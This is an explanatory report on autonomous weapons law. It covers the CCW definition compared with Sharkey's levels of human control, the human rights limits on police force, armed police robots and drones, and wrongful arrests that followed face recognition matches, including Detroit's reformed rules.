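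Russia told the other parties in September 2026 that human control is an important means of complying with the law, but that each state should decide on its "specific forms and methods". It saw no convincing reason for new restrictions and thought that autonomous weapons could reduce the harm of war. On this view, Russia could decide that programming a V2U before launch is enough human control, and other states would have no agreed standard for challenging that decision.

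None of the four calls for a person to judge every attack on every kind of target. Türkiye warned against "constant direct human control" at every phase, but even the main campaigners for a treaty do not ask for that. The four disagree about who should set the limits for indirect control. Human Rights Watch and the ICRC want a treaty to set at least some of them, while the United States and Russia want to decide for themselves. An army can usually keep its mission limits secret, so if each state sets its own, it is also hard for anyone else to tell how strict they are.

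### How the agreed wording sorts Sharkey's levels

The December draft covers a system that can find, choose and attack a target "without intervention by a human operator". It adds that a weapon does not escape the definition because a human has set the parameters of the target. On the last day of the session, as a United Nations transcript records, in den Bosch stressed that the final definition depends on what a system "is capable of", not on its purpose or main function. The likely results for Sharkey's levels 2 to 5 are these:

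| Level | Sharkey's verdict in 2018 | Under the experts' definition |
|---|---|---|
| 2: a program lists targets and a human chooses | Could be acceptable | Not covered, because a human selects the target |
| 3: a program selects a target and a human must approve | Unacceptable | Not covered, because nothing happens without the human |
| 4: a program selects a target and a human can veto | Unacceptable | Covered, because the weapon can complete the attack if the human does nothing |
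| 5: a program selects and attacks without human involvement | Unacceptable | Covered, and permitted if it meets the requirement of control and human judgement |

The line in the experts' definition therefore falls between levels 3 and 4, whereas Sharkey puts it between levels 2 and 3, and the experts do not prohibit any level as such. Their definition does not cover an operator who approves a computer's targets every few seconds, or targeting programs such as Lavender and Maven. International humanitarian law still applies to attacks made in these ways, but the new text adds no rules for them. The December draft asked states to reduce automation bias, but only for weapons that can attack without anyone's approval. Most experiments on this bias involve people who act on a computer's advice, as operators do at levels 2 and 3.

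The capability test works well for weapons that change mode. It covers a drone that selects and attacks targets by itself only when jamming cuts its radio link, even on a mission when the link never fails. It also covers a naval gun with an automatic mode, although the December draft left open the possibility of excluding certain types of system later.

In den Bosch also recorded how the group understood a "specific group of targets", a phrase that limits the definition. It means a group that the people planning or carrying out the attack have identified, such as a particular formation of vehicles, and not a category from which the weapon selects targets. Russia's Molniya, whose operator locks on to a target, would therefore fall outside the definition. A V2U that searches for vehicles would fall inside it, and so would the commander's munition, because she chose a type of launcher rather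 than a particular one. The Pentagon's directive makes almost the same distinction.

The final text covers armed conflict only, so it does not reach a police force that uses the same machine.

### The votes and the new mandate

The General Assembly decides by majority, so its votes show support that the CCW's consensus rule can hide. In October 2026, 163 states voted in its disarmament committee for a resolution on autonomous weapons. The 2025 resolution had received 156 votes in the committee, according to Stop Killer Robots (2025), and had urged the CCW parties to complete their draft "with a view to future negotiation". The United States and Russia opposed the 2025 texts, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. Such resolutions do not bind states, and a large majority without the main military powers does not show how those powers will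 behave.

Support for a treaty grew faster inside the CCW process. In September 2025, 42 states said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the rolling text. A year later, 76 states supported moving to negotiations, including six that were not parties to the convention. Halfway through the CCW's Review Conference in November 2026, 98 states supported a binding instrument, according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. Supporting a binding instrument is not quite the same as being ready to negotiate from a particular draft, but support has clearly risen.

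The experts had recommended that the conference endorse their text and decide by consensus what to do next. Austria wanted a mandate to negotiate a protocol, and said more deliberation would not settle what the group had failed to settle in its last week. The ICRC wanted negotiations in 2027. Russia wanted the group to remain a forum for discussion, and China asked for a mandate that everyone could accept.

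American and Russian opposition ruled out a treaty mandate, Jurist reported. On 21 November the parties agreed instead to two more years of drafting, without deciding whether the result would be legally binding. The experts could still produce either a protocol that binds the states that join it or a non-binding political declaration.

The deleted provisions could return, since the September text leaves the outcome of later negotiations open, and in den Bosch said the paragraph on manufacture and transfer might become part of those negotiations. But the states that opposed these provisions can block them again. If they do, the governments that want binding limits on autonomous weapons will have to accept a weaker text or negotiate elsewhere, as the opponents of landmines did.

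## Why the law on police force is stricter than the law of war

A police force that used autonomous weapons would be bound by international human rights law, which permits far less killing than the law of war. Christof Heyns, who had proposed moratoria on autonomous weapons as a UN special rapporteur, said in 2014 that the questions about armed drones and autonomous systems in war "intensify when they are used in ordinary policing". In *A drone is not a cop*, a statement on the website of ICLA, a law institute at the University of Pretoria, he explained that a state has a very different relationship with the people it protects than with its enemies.

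### Killing by status and killing to stop a threat

Suppose a man with a rifle walks at night along a fence guarded by a sentry gun with a camera. If the fence is on a front line and the man is an enemy soldier, the guards may kill him because he is a combatant. They may do so without warning, even if he is walking away, unless he has surrendered or is too badly wounded to defend himself. If the fence marks a border in peacetime, the man might be a hunter, a smuggler or a farmer. The guards may not shoot him for carrying a rifle, or even for climbing the fence, and have to judge what he is about to do.

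The United Nations' *Basic Principles on the Use of Force and Firearms* (1990), which a UN crime congress adopted in Havana, set out the police standard. Officers must:

1. try non-violent means first, as far as possible, and use force only if other means are ineffective or hold no promise of working;
2. keep the force in proportion to the seriousness of the offence and the legitimate aim, and minimise injury;
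3. fire at a person only to defend themselves or others against an imminent threat of death or serious injury, to prevent a particularly serious crime involving a grave threat to life, to arrest someone who presents such a danger and resists, or to prevent that person's escape, and only if less extreme means are insufficient;
4. identify themselves and give a clear warning before firing, with time for the person to respond, unless this would endanger someone or be pointless;
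5. kill intentionally only when this is "strictly unavoidable in order to protect life";
6. get medical help to the injured and report the incident, so that an independent authority can review it.

The word "and" in the rule on arrests means that police may fire only at someone who is both dangerous and resisting. Human Rights Watch's 2014 and 2025 reports both quote the rule with "or", which would seem to let police fire at people who resist arrest but threaten nobody.

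Although the Basic Principles are not a treaty, many of their key norms are widely recognized as binding international law, according to Geneva Academy's *Use of Force in Law Enforcement and the Right to Life*. The main treaty behind them is the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights of 1966, which forbids states to deprive anyone of life "arbitrarily". States cannot suspend this rule even in an emergency. National laws do not always meet the standard, and Heyns, in *Report of the Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions*, called for a concerted effort to bring them into line.

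The two bodies of law differ most on these points:

| Question | Law of war | Police force under human rights law |
|---|---|---|
| Whom may the state kill intentionally? | Enemy combatants, and civilians while they take a direct part in hostilities | Someone whose threat to life leaves no other way to protect it |
| Must it try other means first? | Generally not | Yes, including persuasion and arrest |
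| Must it give a warning? | Before attacks that may affect civilians, if circumstances permit | Before firing at a person, unless this would be dangerous or pointless |
| What does proportionality compare? | Expected civilian harm and military advantage | The force used and the threat it is meant to stop |

The right to life still applies in war, but lawyers generally use the law of war to decide which wartime killings are arbitrary. Whether a killing is lawful can therefore depend on whether an armed conflict exists, which gives governments a reason to say that one does. In 2025, the Trump administration told Congress that the United States was in an armed conflict with drug cartels, and US forces attacked boats that the administration said were carrying drugs. The UN's human rights chief said the attacks violated human rights law.

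### How the wartime arguments change

The objection that machines cannot judge intentions is stronger for policing than for war. In an August 2014 report to the United Nations General Assembly, Heyns wrote that police have a "much stronger duty" than soldiers to consider each individual case, including what the person intends. In war, some target profiles, such as a particular model of tank, fit only lawful targets, but police may not shoot any type of person on sight. Even a sentry gun that recognised rifles perfectly could not determine from that alone whether it could lawfully fire at the person holding one.

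A designer could instead give the gun a profile of behaviour, such as aiming a firearm at someone. This profile is closer to the legal test, but it would also fit a plain-clothes officer, an actor, or a shopkeeper holding a robber until the police arrive. The gun would still have to determine that nothing short of shooting would work. Heyns added that unmanned systems generally cannot capture anyone, so a machine that can only fire or do nothing is poorly suited to a job that normally ends in an arrest. UN News' *Growing use of drones in law enforcement may violate human rights* reports that he told the General Assembly such systems "can hardly do what police officers are supposed to do". Police are supposed to use the minimum force required and to help people who need it.

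By 2016, Heyns had concluded that weapons without meaningful human control should have no role in law enforcement. He accepted that automation could help an officer who kept meaningful control, but thought the officer would then have a greater responsibility to use force well.

Much of the dispute over Arkin's ethical governor concerned how many civilian deaths a military target could justify. That question does not arise in policing, because police have no military advantage to weigh against a bystander's life. They may sometimes put bystanders at risk, as in a hostage rescue, but only to save lives, and even that purpose does not always justify killing them. In 2006, Germany's Constitutional Court struck down a law that would have let the air force save people on the ground by shooting down a hijacked airliner with innocent passengers aboard.

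Most of the military reasons for autonomy are also weak in policing. Police seldom face 20 missiles at once or lose every radio link to jamming. A police force may be short of officers, but human rights law does not lower the standard for that reason.

Arkin's claim that a robot need not protect itself is a reason to prefer it to a frightened soldier in war, but in policing it is mostly a reason to leave the robot unarmed. Self-defence is one of the main grounds on which a police officer may shoot, and a robot has no life to defend. A suspect who fires only at a robot is damaging equipment, and the robot could wait, talk, or block a doorway while the officers stay behind cover. The same applies to a remotely controlled robot, whose operator is just as safe. Heyns wrote that technology which helps police to moderate their use of force brings "heightened responsibility".

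The exception is the defence of other people. If a gunman is firing into a crowd, each second of delay may mean another death, and a machine that acts quickly might save more people than one that waits. This is the best case for an armed police robot, but such emergencies are rare, and a person could still control the shot.

### Human Rights Watch's arguments from human rights

Human Rights Watch's *Shaking the Foundations* (2014) argued that fully autonomous weapons threatened the right to life, the right to a remedy and human dignity. The organization's *A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025) repeated these arguments and added peaceful assembly, non-discrimination and privacy. Bonnie Docherty was the main author of both, so the later report is not independent support for the earlier one.

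Human Rights Watch assesses autonomous weapons against the conditions that the **right to life** places on the use of force. Force must be necessary, but a machine that can see a gun may still misread a tone of voice or a facial expression. People may not know how to behave in front of a machine, and their fear may look like a threat. Lethal force must be a last resort, but an officer can appeal to a person's reason and emotions in ways that a machine cannot. Force must also be proportionate, which takes judgment about matters such as a suspect's mental state. Compassion also helps officers hold back.

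The 2014 report relied heavily on the claim that machines cannot identify with people. The 2025 report is more careful, acknowledging that companies sell video software that they say can recognise weapons, and limiting some of its doubts to the present. Both reports say there is "little prospect" of a machine that could defuse a standoff. That now looks too confident, since language models can hold long conversations with distressed people, but neither report has evidence on whether an armed and frightened person would listen to one. Technical progress does less to weaken the argument about people's reactions, because a better camera does not help a frightened person work out how to surrender to an autonomous weapon.

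The argument from peaceful assembly is the most specific to policing. A demonstration can include pushing and blocked traffic without being violent, and violence by a few people does not take away the rights of the rest. Protesters may wear helmets and gas masks or carry mock weapons. An autonomous weapon would have to distinguish an attacker from someone acting in self-defence in a crowd. Maina Kiai, then the UN special rapporteur on assembly, and Heyns recommended in 2016 that officers "remain personally in control of the actual delivery or release of force". This would rule out Sharkey's levels 4 and 5, because at both a weapon can fire without a person deciding to release force. Level 3, which requires a person to approve each attack, might satisfy the wording of the recommendation, though perhaps not its purpose.

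Human Rights Watch also expects a chilling effect, in which people may stay at home because the government owns such weapons, even if it never uses them. This effect is plausible but hard to separate from the fear that armed police and ordinary surveillance drones already cause.

On **non-discrimination**, the 2025 report cites a study of three commercial programs that guessed people's gender from photographs. The programs misclassified light-skinned men at most 0.8% of the time, but misclassified darker-skinned women more than 20% of the time in one program and more than 34% in the other two. An acceptable average error rate can therefore hide large differences between groups. Because the study tested only gender classification, its figures do not measure how often a weapon would mistake someone for a threat.

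The examples involving disability are closer to police work. A program might mistake a cane for a gun, a deaf person might not respond to a spoken command, and a blind person might miss a visual warning. Human Rights Watch describes a test in which a model would have used force against someone travelling backwards in a wheelchair. More data only raised the model's confidence that the wheelchair should be moving forwards. Human officers also misread disabled people, but another officer can correct them immediately, whereas every copy of a program may make the same mistake.

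The argument from privacy is weaker. Human Rights Watch holds that developing weapons with AI would probably require mass surveillance, which it considers neither necessary nor proportionate. Yet developers could train some systems with paid actors or simulated scenes, and a gun that reacts to movement needs no personal data. The report also doubts that the data would serve a legitimate aim, because the weapons would violate other rights, so this part of the argument depends on the others. However, the report does identify a real dilemma in that correcting a program's errors about a minority may require collecting more data about that minority.

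Because of the **right to a remedy**, the accountability gap could put a state in breach of the law. Under the covenant, states must investigate alleged violations, prosecute serious ones and provide reparations, and a failure to investigate can itself be a violation. The Basic Principles also give relatives access to an independent process, including a court. The gap may be narrower in policing than in war in one respect, because the combat immunity that shields American weapons contractors should not protect a company that sells a robot to a city's police.

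On **dignity**, both reports raise much the same objection to killing by machine as campaigners raise about war. Heyns extended it to weapons not meant to kill. He thought using unmanned systems against striking mine workers could easily seem "less than human treatment", even if the force was less lethal. Two years earlier, police in his own country, South Africa, had shot dead 34 striking miners at Marikana, so human officers do not guarantee dignity or restraint. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Human Rights Law*, a chapter of a Leiden University thesis, is more optimistic about the technology and accepts that such weapons may come to meet the legal rules on force, but it holds that their regular use by police would still violate dignity.

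### A force that would never refuse

*Losing Humanity* warned that robots would never refuse a dictator's order to fire on the country's own people, a warning that applies most directly to policing. *Shaking the Foundations* repeated it and noted that even hardened troops can turn on a leader who gives such an order. Duck of Minerva's *Autonomous Weapons and Incentives for Oppression* (2016) added that authoritarian governments would have strong incentives to buy autonomous weapons for use at home. Those that could not develop their own might buy them openly or on the black market.

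The law on police force relies partly on officers refusing unlawful orders. Under the Basic Principles, governments may not punish officers who, in compliance with the rules, refuse an order to use force. Officers cannot use obedience as a defence if they knew that an order to use deadly force was manifestly unlawful and had a reasonable chance to refuse. An autonomous weapon removes the officer who could be protected for refusing or punished for obeying. People must still launch and repair the machines, and they could refuse, but a ruler would need far fewer of them than police officers, and they might never see the crowd the machines are used against.

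Soldiers' refusal to attack protesters can matter, but it often fails to prevent repression. In Romania in December 1989, the army fired on protesters and then changed sides, and the regime fell within days. In Beijing six months earlier, General Xu Qinxian had refused to lead his troops against demonstrators, but the army went in without him and killed at least several hundred people. Human forces are therefore an unreliable protection against repression, but a ruler planning a massacre has to consider the risk of mutiny, which would largely disappear with enough autonomous weapons.

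This is one of the strongest arguments against autonomous police weapons because it does not depend on the machines making mistakes. A treaty might not help, since a government willing to shoot protesters may not join or obey one. Limits on sales could still make the weapons harder to get, and in 2014 Heyns suggested considering export licences for new police weapons. The paragraph on transfers that negotiators removed from the CCW text would have done little to prevent such sales, because a dictator could still have bought a weapon that had some lawful military use.

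### How far the rules reach police and borders

The CCW experts' text covers only armed conflict because it builds on international humanitarian law (CCW GGE, December 2025 draft). The convention has a similar limit. A 2001 amendment extended it to civil wars, for the parties that accepted the change, but excluded riots and isolated acts of violence. The amendment also lets later protocols set their own scope, so the parties could extend a protocol on autonomous weapons to policing if they all agreed.

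The rules of war do not automatically apply to police, and for some weapons they are stricter than the rules for policing. The Chemical Weapons Convention forbids tear gas as a method of warfare but allows police to use it for riot control. In contrast, the treaty banning antipersonnel mines applies "under any circumstances". Human Rights Watch wants a treaty on autonomous weapons to apply just as broadly. Its proposed general duty of human control covers the "use of force" by both soldiers and police.

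Borders are harder to classify. The Basic Principles cover soldiers who exercise police powers, so a government cannot avoid them by giving a border post to the army. If the country is at war, the guards may attack enemy soldiers under the law of war, but a family fleeing across the same line is still protected by human rights law. Geneva Academy's *Defending the Boundary* concludes that the law of war would never be the only law governing autonomous weapons, and often would not be the main one. According to RULAC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, the study's example is an autonomous sentry that secures a perimeter, such as an international border. A sentry that fires at anyone who crosses a line treats everyone there as a target, which police may not do. E. Tendayi Achiume, then the UN special rapporteur on racism, warned in 2020 of the dangers to refugees and migrants if states put such weapons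 on their borders.

A state can also use force outside its borders without being at war. In *Can robcop serve and protect within the confines of law enforcement rules*, Chengeta (2016) expects autonomous weapons to revive a dispute caused by armed drones over whether a state's human rights duties apply abroad. He also expects governments to be as secretive about autonomous weapons as they have been about drones.

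The most specific international guidance on using autonomous weapons within a country comes from the UN Human Rights Committee, the experts who interpret the covenant. In 2019, the committee said that states should not develop or use autonomous weapons "lacking in human compassion and judgment" unless it has been established that their use conforms with the right to life. This puts the burden of proof on the government that wants the weapon. In 2020, the committee said that police must never use fully autonomous weapons with lethal force against people at an assembly. Its interpretations carry authority but are not binding in themselves, and China has never ratified the covenant.

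The committee's rule for assemblies mentions only lethal force, so it does not clearly cover a machine that fires tear gas or rubber bullets. The UN human rights chief's recommendation of the same year does cover "less-lethal" force. The recommendation is the better rule for policing, because the law requires the minimum force even when nobody is likely to die. Amnesty International points out that rubber bullets and electric stun darts can kill. Heyns came to regret the word "lethal" in the name of the CCW talks because it left out less-lethal weapons.

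In 2024, Morris Tidball-Binz, one of Heyns's successors, called on states to pledge voluntarily not to use autonomous weapons within their own borders. A government could do this without waiting for the CCW parties to agree, and its legislature could make the pledge binding on the police.

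## Police robots, armed drones and face recognition judged by the same tests

Police in the United States have killed one person with a robot, and an officer was steering it. Most police drones carry only cameras. The police tool that most resembles a weapon proposing its own targets is face recognition software, which applies no force but suggests whom to arrest. Sharkey devised his five levels for attacks, but they also fit these tools if the "target" is the person the police act against. The level then depends on what the machine decides and what it leaves to the officer:

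| Tool | What the machine decides | What people decide | Nearest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dallas bomb robot (2016) | Nothing | Whom to kill, and when to set off the explosive | 1 |
| Drone sent to an emergency call | When to take off and how to get there | What to film, and whether to send officers | None: it picks nobody out and applies no force |
| Axon's proposed Taser drone (2022) | When to take off, on detecting gunfire | Presumably whom to shock | 1, but with little time |
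| Face recognition search of a photograph | Which stored faces look most like the suspect | Which face to follow up, and whether to arrest | 2 for the examiner, 3 for a detective who receives one name |
| Live face recognition | Which passer-by resembles someone on a watchlist | Whether to stop that person | 3 |

### Dallas and San Francisco

In July 2016, Micah Xavier Johnson shot and killed five Dallas police officers and wounded seven more during a protest, then barricaded himself in a parking garage. PBS (2016) reported that he told negotiators he had planted bombs in the area. After hours of talks, he began firing again with an assault rifle, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Dallas police used a robot to kill a gunman* (2016). The police attached an explosive charge to the arm of a bomb-disposal robot, drove the robot to him and detonated the charge. It weighed about a pound, according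 to the police statement in 6abc's *Using Robot to Kill Cop-Shooting Suspect Was 'Last Resort,' Dallas PD Says* (2016).

The robot was not autonomous. In Scientific American's *Are Robots Still Just "Tools" When They Are Used to Kill?*, the AI professor Toby Walsh compared it to a remotely controlled Predator drone. The killing was at Sharkey's level 1, and the officers probably met most of his conditions. They knew what Johnson had done, had hours to deliberate, and could have called off the explosion until the last moment.

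The case is contested instead because police may kill intentionally only when nothing else will protect life. Police chief David Brown said that other options would have exposed officers to grave danger. That is a good reason not to storm the garage, but it does not settle whether officers could have kept their distance and waited. That depends partly on whether Johnson could still hit anyone from where he was. Officers can be in complete control of a weapon and still use it unnecessarily, so Sharkey's conditions cannot replace the law on police force.

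San Francisco's dispute was also about remote-controlled robots. On 29 November 2022, its Board of Supervisors voted 8 to 3 for a policy that let high-ranking officers authorise robots to use potentially lethal force. The police chief called this a "last resort option" in the San Francisco Police Department's *San Francisco Police Issue Statement Regarding the Use of Remote-Controlled Robots* (2022). A week later, after a protest outside City Hall, the supervisors unanimously banned such use "for now" and sent the question back to a committee, according to OPB's *San Francisco supervisors bar police robots from using deadly force for now* (2022). One supervisor, Dean Preston, said there was no place for killer police robots in the city, according to the International Business Times. That objection would apply even if an officer closely controlled the robot.

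The ban covers only deadly force. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, wants such rules to cover drones as well as robots, and to forbid both from using pepper spray, rubber bullets and Tasers too.

### Axon's Taser drone

Axon makes the Taser, a weapon that disables people with an electric shock. The company asked its AI ethics board, a panel of outside experts, about mounting a Taser on a drone. Input reported that the original proposal limited the drone to situations where it might keep an officer from firing a gun. The Markup (2023) reported that the board considered the idea for more than a year and that a majority advised against even a pilot study.

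A few weeks later, after a gunman had killed 19 pupils and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas, chief executive Rick Smith announced a much broader plan to station the drones in schools and other likely targets. He compared them to fire sprinklers. Nine ethics board members resigned on 6 June 2022. In the Policing Project's *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022), they also objected to the surveillance, because the plan would surround those places with cameras streaming live video. Axon said it had paused the project, according to Government Fleet's *Axon Pauses Development of Active Shooter Response Drone* (2022).

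*Ethics Team Scuttles Taser Drone* explains that in Smith's book on the idea, the drone takes off automatically when a microphone with AI software detects gunfire. The software would therefore choose the time and place, even if a person chose whom to shock. That person would suddenly be looking down a school corridor, already believing there was a gunman in it, and could mistake a teacher running with something in her hand for the attacker. The arrangement is nominally level 1, but the alarm acts as a suggestion, and the operator would have little time to resist it and little knowledge of the scene.

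### What police were flying by 2026

The fastest-growing use of police drones is the "drone as first responder" programme, which sends a camera drone to an emergency call. In San Rafael, California, a police lieutenant told the city council that the drones can deploy automatically to the caller's address or GPS position, Government Technology reported. Los Angeles police made about 3,000 flights in a six-month pilot and planned to buy 24 drones, according to *LAPD on Track to Launch Drone as First Responder Program* (2026). US Customs and Border Protection has experimented with unarmed robot dogs at the border, according to the ACLU of South Dakota.

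Some restraints on arming these machines are only company policies, which can change. Skydio, a large American maker of police drones, wrote in 2020 that it would not put weapons on them. In June 2026, its chief executive, Adam Bry, said the company had been wrong to suggest that it would stop the military from doing so. He was answering a question about soldiers, not police, but he also said that the people risking their lives should decide how to use a drone. In November, Axon became the exclusive distributor of Skydio's drones to police in the United States and Canada in a $1.2 billion deal (Roebuck, 2026, *Axon to become exclusive distributor of Skydio drones to police*). Axon, which designed a Taser drone, now has a much larger fleet it could arm, although the deal to sell camera drones does not revive that project.

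City policies can change quickly too. In June 2026, the New Orleans police website carried a drone manual that allowed weapons with the superintendent's written approval, according to 404 Media's *New Orleans Cops Published Policy Document Allowing Weaponized Drones*. Two months earlier, a police captain had told the council that the drones in the French Quarter were unarmed. A local activist group noticed the new wording and began calling council members, and the version dated 1 July banned all weapons. The police said the June manual was only a draft.

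Drones that use force are arriving in schools first. Schools in Florida, Georgia and Colorado are installing drones that can smash windows, spray pepper gel and ram an attacker at 60 miles an hour, according to AllK12's *Schools Are Getting Pepper-Spraying Drones to Combat Active Shooters* (2026). A teacher activates them, and nobody has used them in a real shooting. EFF objects that the demonstrations it has seen online mostly involve stationary mannequins. A better test would include children running in both directions and an armed guard, because picking out the attacker is the hardest task. If software did the picking, the drone would raise all the problems of a weapon that selects targets, even though its gel is unlikely to kill.

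### Bans and their exceptions

Guariglia (2026) writes in *Four Things a Bill Prohibiting Weaponized Police Drones and Robots Must Do* that lawmakers and residents across the United States are discovering that no laws protect them from armed police drones and robots. This is true in many places, but by 2017 five states, including Nevada and Oregon, had banned anyone from using armed drones, and Maine and Virginia had barred police from using them, according to TheBlaze (2017). North Dakota, by contrast, decided in 2015 to allow police drones to carry less-lethal weapons such as stun guns and tear gas. Federal aviation rules prohibit flying a drone with a "dangerous weapon", but they do not apply to ground robots.

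Massachusetts may adopt one of the strictest laws on armed robots and drones. On 20 May 2026, its House of Representatives voted 155 to 1 for *An Act relative to civil rights and technology* (Massachusetts House of Representatives, 2026). The bill would make it a crime to possess or operate an armed robot or drone, and it counts chemical irritants and rubber bullets as weapons. Police could still use an armed robot to dispose of explosives, or to destroy property when someone's life is in imminent danger, but they would have to report all such uses quarterly. The bill was still under review that summer (Mintz, 2026).

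This bill would not allow police to repeat what they did in Dallas, because killing a gunman is neither bomb disposal nor the destruction of property. But it might allow them to blow open a wall even if a gunman was behind it. The required report of the "target and objective" would help a court decide whether the wall was the target.

Other lawmakers want to keep less-lethal force available. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a bill against armed robots because police sometimes use remotely operated ones to drive armed, barricaded suspects into the open, according to Police Magazine. A US Senate bill introduced in April 2026 would set up a pilot programme for police drones with non-lethal weapons in shootings, according to Bill Sponsor's *Deescalation Drone Pilot Program Act of 2026* (2026). Human Rights Watch has supported a broader ban, and its *Don't Arm Robots in Policing* (2021)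 presents a New York City bill against arming police robots as a model.

### The police case: distance, time and fewer shootings

Police want these machines mainly because they let officers stay at a distance. An officer standing in front of an armed man may have to shoot within a second to survive, but one watching him through a drone's camera can wait. In June 2026, the sheriff's office in Sacramento County, California, said it had used a drone carrying a magnet to take an armed suspect's weapon during a standoff, so no officer had to reach for it (*California Deputies Used Drone With Magnet to Disarm Suspect During Standoff*, 2026).

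Drones can also arrive sooner. A pilot program in Oceanside, California, halved response times for top-priority calls, according to Police1's *Calif. police announce expansion of DFR system* (2026). Axon says some agencies using Skydio's system cut theirs by as much as 65%, but this is a seller's figure for the best results. Many flights have nothing to do with shootings. In Chula Vista, California, drones often answered low-risk calls, such as those about loud music or homeless people, according to an analysis cited in EFF's *Hundreds of Drone-as-First-Responder Programs Could Soon Be Launched Across the Country* (2026).

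None of these figures measures whether police shoot fewer people when they use drones. A police force could test this by sending drones to a random half of its calls about armed people and comparing injuries with those at the other half. Until somebody does this, the claim that drones reduce shootings is a reasonable hope supported by individual cases.

The case is strongest for unarmed drones. A camera that shows officers the scene before they arrive helps them meet Sharkey's conditions, because they know more about the situation, can watch it change and have longer to think. Arming the drone would let them end a standoff from a distance, perhaps with a shock instead of a bullet. But it would also make force easier to use, and the Policing Project's *Force* reports the worry that officers may use it more readily against a figure on a screen. It recommends a moratorium on all force by police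 robots, including less-lethal force, while researchers study the effects. That seems the better policy for now, since an unarmed drone already gives police most of the distance and time.

### Arrests that began with a computer's suggestion

In a face recognition search, an examiner submits a picture of an unknown suspect, often from a security camera. The software compares it with a database, such as one of arrest photographs, and returns the most similar faces. If the suspect is not in the database, every face it returns belongs to someone else. The examiner is then in the position Sharkey warned about at level 2, choosing from a list while assuming that one of the answers must be right. A detective who receives only the name the examiner chose is at level 3.

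Kimberlee Williams, a grandmother in Oklahoma, spent six months in jail because of such a search. Someone had withdrawn thousands of dollars from other people's accounts at banks in Maryland, a state she had never visited. Yu and Wessler, of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), describe how a bank investigator sent a picture to an email list, and a recipient ran it through face recognition and replied with her name. The investigator told police in one county that software had identified her. Police in two other counties learned only that someone had "recognized" her and that she was a suspect in the first county's case. The software's match now looked like another police force's finding, so the detectives who received it had no way of knowing that they should distrust it.

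Yu and Wessler list 14 people whom American police wrongly arrested after a false face recognition match. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* gives at least nine as of March 2026. Both figures are minimums, because police rarely disclose that they used the software. Nobody has counted the correct matches, so we can't calculate how often a match leads to a wrongful arrest.

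What the cases do show is how each of the usual checks can fail:

| Check | How it failed |
|---|---|
| An officer compares the photographs | The software had already selected a lookalike, so the officer saw a resemblance, as with Kimberlee Williams |
| A witness views a lineup | The lookalike stood out among people who resembled the suspect less; this contributed to at least seven arrests |
| Police check the suspect's appearance | Trevis Williams was eight inches taller and 70 pounds heavier than the man police wanted; Porcha Woodruff was eight months pregnant |
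| Police check where the suspect was | They seem not to have checked in at least four cases in which the person lived far from the crime |
| A laboratory tests the evidence | Police arrested Nijeer Parks without waiting for DNA and fingerprint results |
| A magistrate reviews the warrant | In Robert Williams's case, a detective allegedly left out facts that the magistrate needed |

The lineup is the most misleading of these checks because it looks like independent evidence. When a witness picks the person the software matched, the choice rests partly on the same resemblance, so it adds little to the evidence from the match.

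These failures occurred in multiple police departments. A *Washington Post* investigation in January 2025 found 23 departments with detailed records of their face recognition searches. Fifteen of them had arrested people on a match without independent evidence, Biometric Update reports. One police report called an uncorroborated result a "100% match", according to text in the AI Incident Database.

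This looks like the automation bias that psychologists found in simulated cockpits, but the ACLU of Florida suggests poor training, pressure to close cases and racism as other possible causes, and says it does not know which is responsible. It is more confident that written warnings do not work, because officers made these arrests despite disclaimers that a match was not enough.

### Detroit's reform

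In January 2020, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams for shoplifting after a false match. The city agreed in 2024 to pay him $300,000 and change its rules, as White (2024), in *Facial recognition technology incorrectly flagged a man as a shoplifting suspect*, reported. The settlement, attached to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Stipulated Order of Voluntary Dismissal With Prejudice* (2024), includes these rules:

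- Police may search only still images, and only for serious violent crimes or home invasions. They may not use live or mobile face recognition.
- Two examiners and a supervisor must sign off on a match, and the report must list anything that makes it less reliable, such as poor light.
- Police need other reliable evidence against a suspect before they hold a photo lineup. The officer who runs it must not know which person is the suspect.
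- A match and a lineup together are not enough for an arrest. Police need further independent evidence, and two commanders must approve in writing.

The extra signatures may add little. In Skitka's experiment, a second person did not significantly reduce errors, and three people looking at the same two photographs can all see the same resemblance. The requirement for other evidence is more valuable because it makes police look for facts that do not depend on the face. It would probably have prevented Kimberlee Williams's arrest, since her social media posts placed her in Oklahoma.

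Detroit's facial recognition searches fell from 100 in 2023 to 28 in 2024 and nine in 2025, according to Biometric Update's *Tighter policies lead to fewer facial recognition searches for Detroit police*. Only one of the nine produced a lead. The reform has clearly reduced use, although searches had already fallen from 136 in 2021. There are too few leads to tell whether they have become more accurate, or whether the drop in searches has left crimes unsolved. Indiana has since passed a law with a similar rule on arrests, and more than 20 American cities and other jurisdictions forbid police to use the technology at all.

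Live face recognition leaves much less time for such checks, because once the software flags a passer-by, an officer must decide whether to stop them before they walk away. London police stopped and questioned Shaun Thompson outside an underground station after a false match, according to Blueprint for Free Speech's *Rise in false digital arrests undermines trust in the rule of law*. Britain's first permanent live cameras began operating in Croydon, south London, in October 2025, though no specific act of Parliament authorised them, according to INCLO, a network of civil liberties groups. A short stop does less harm than six months in jail, but the cameras can check everyone who passes.

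### An armed man in a crowd

Suppose a police drone with an electric stun weapon is monitoring a street festival with software that looks for guns. The software flags a man after correctly detecting a pistol in his hand, but he is a visitor who has just taken it from an attacker.

At level 2, the screen shows the man along with four other people who may be armed, and the officer decides whether to act against any of them. She can replay the last minute of video, ask officers on the ground, or tell the man through a loudspeaker to put the pistol down. The replay shows the struggle, so she sends help instead of using the weapon. If she had assumed that one of the five must be the attacker, she might still have shocked the man.

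At level 3, the software draws a red box around him, labels him "armed attacker" and displays a button for her to approve a shock. The pistol is visible, so the label seems correct. Nothing on the screen prompts her to ask how he got it. She could replay the video if she had time, but people are running and the button is in front of her.

At level 4, the drone will fire in five seconds unless she stops it. If she spends those seconds looking for the replay, it will shock the man while she is still in doubt.

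Human officers make the same mistake without software. In Arvada, Colorado, in 2021, an officer shot dead Johnny Hurley, who had just stopped a gunman and was holding the gunman's rifle. The drone could help prevent such a death because its operator is out of danger and can wait, but a five-second countdown would remove that advantage.

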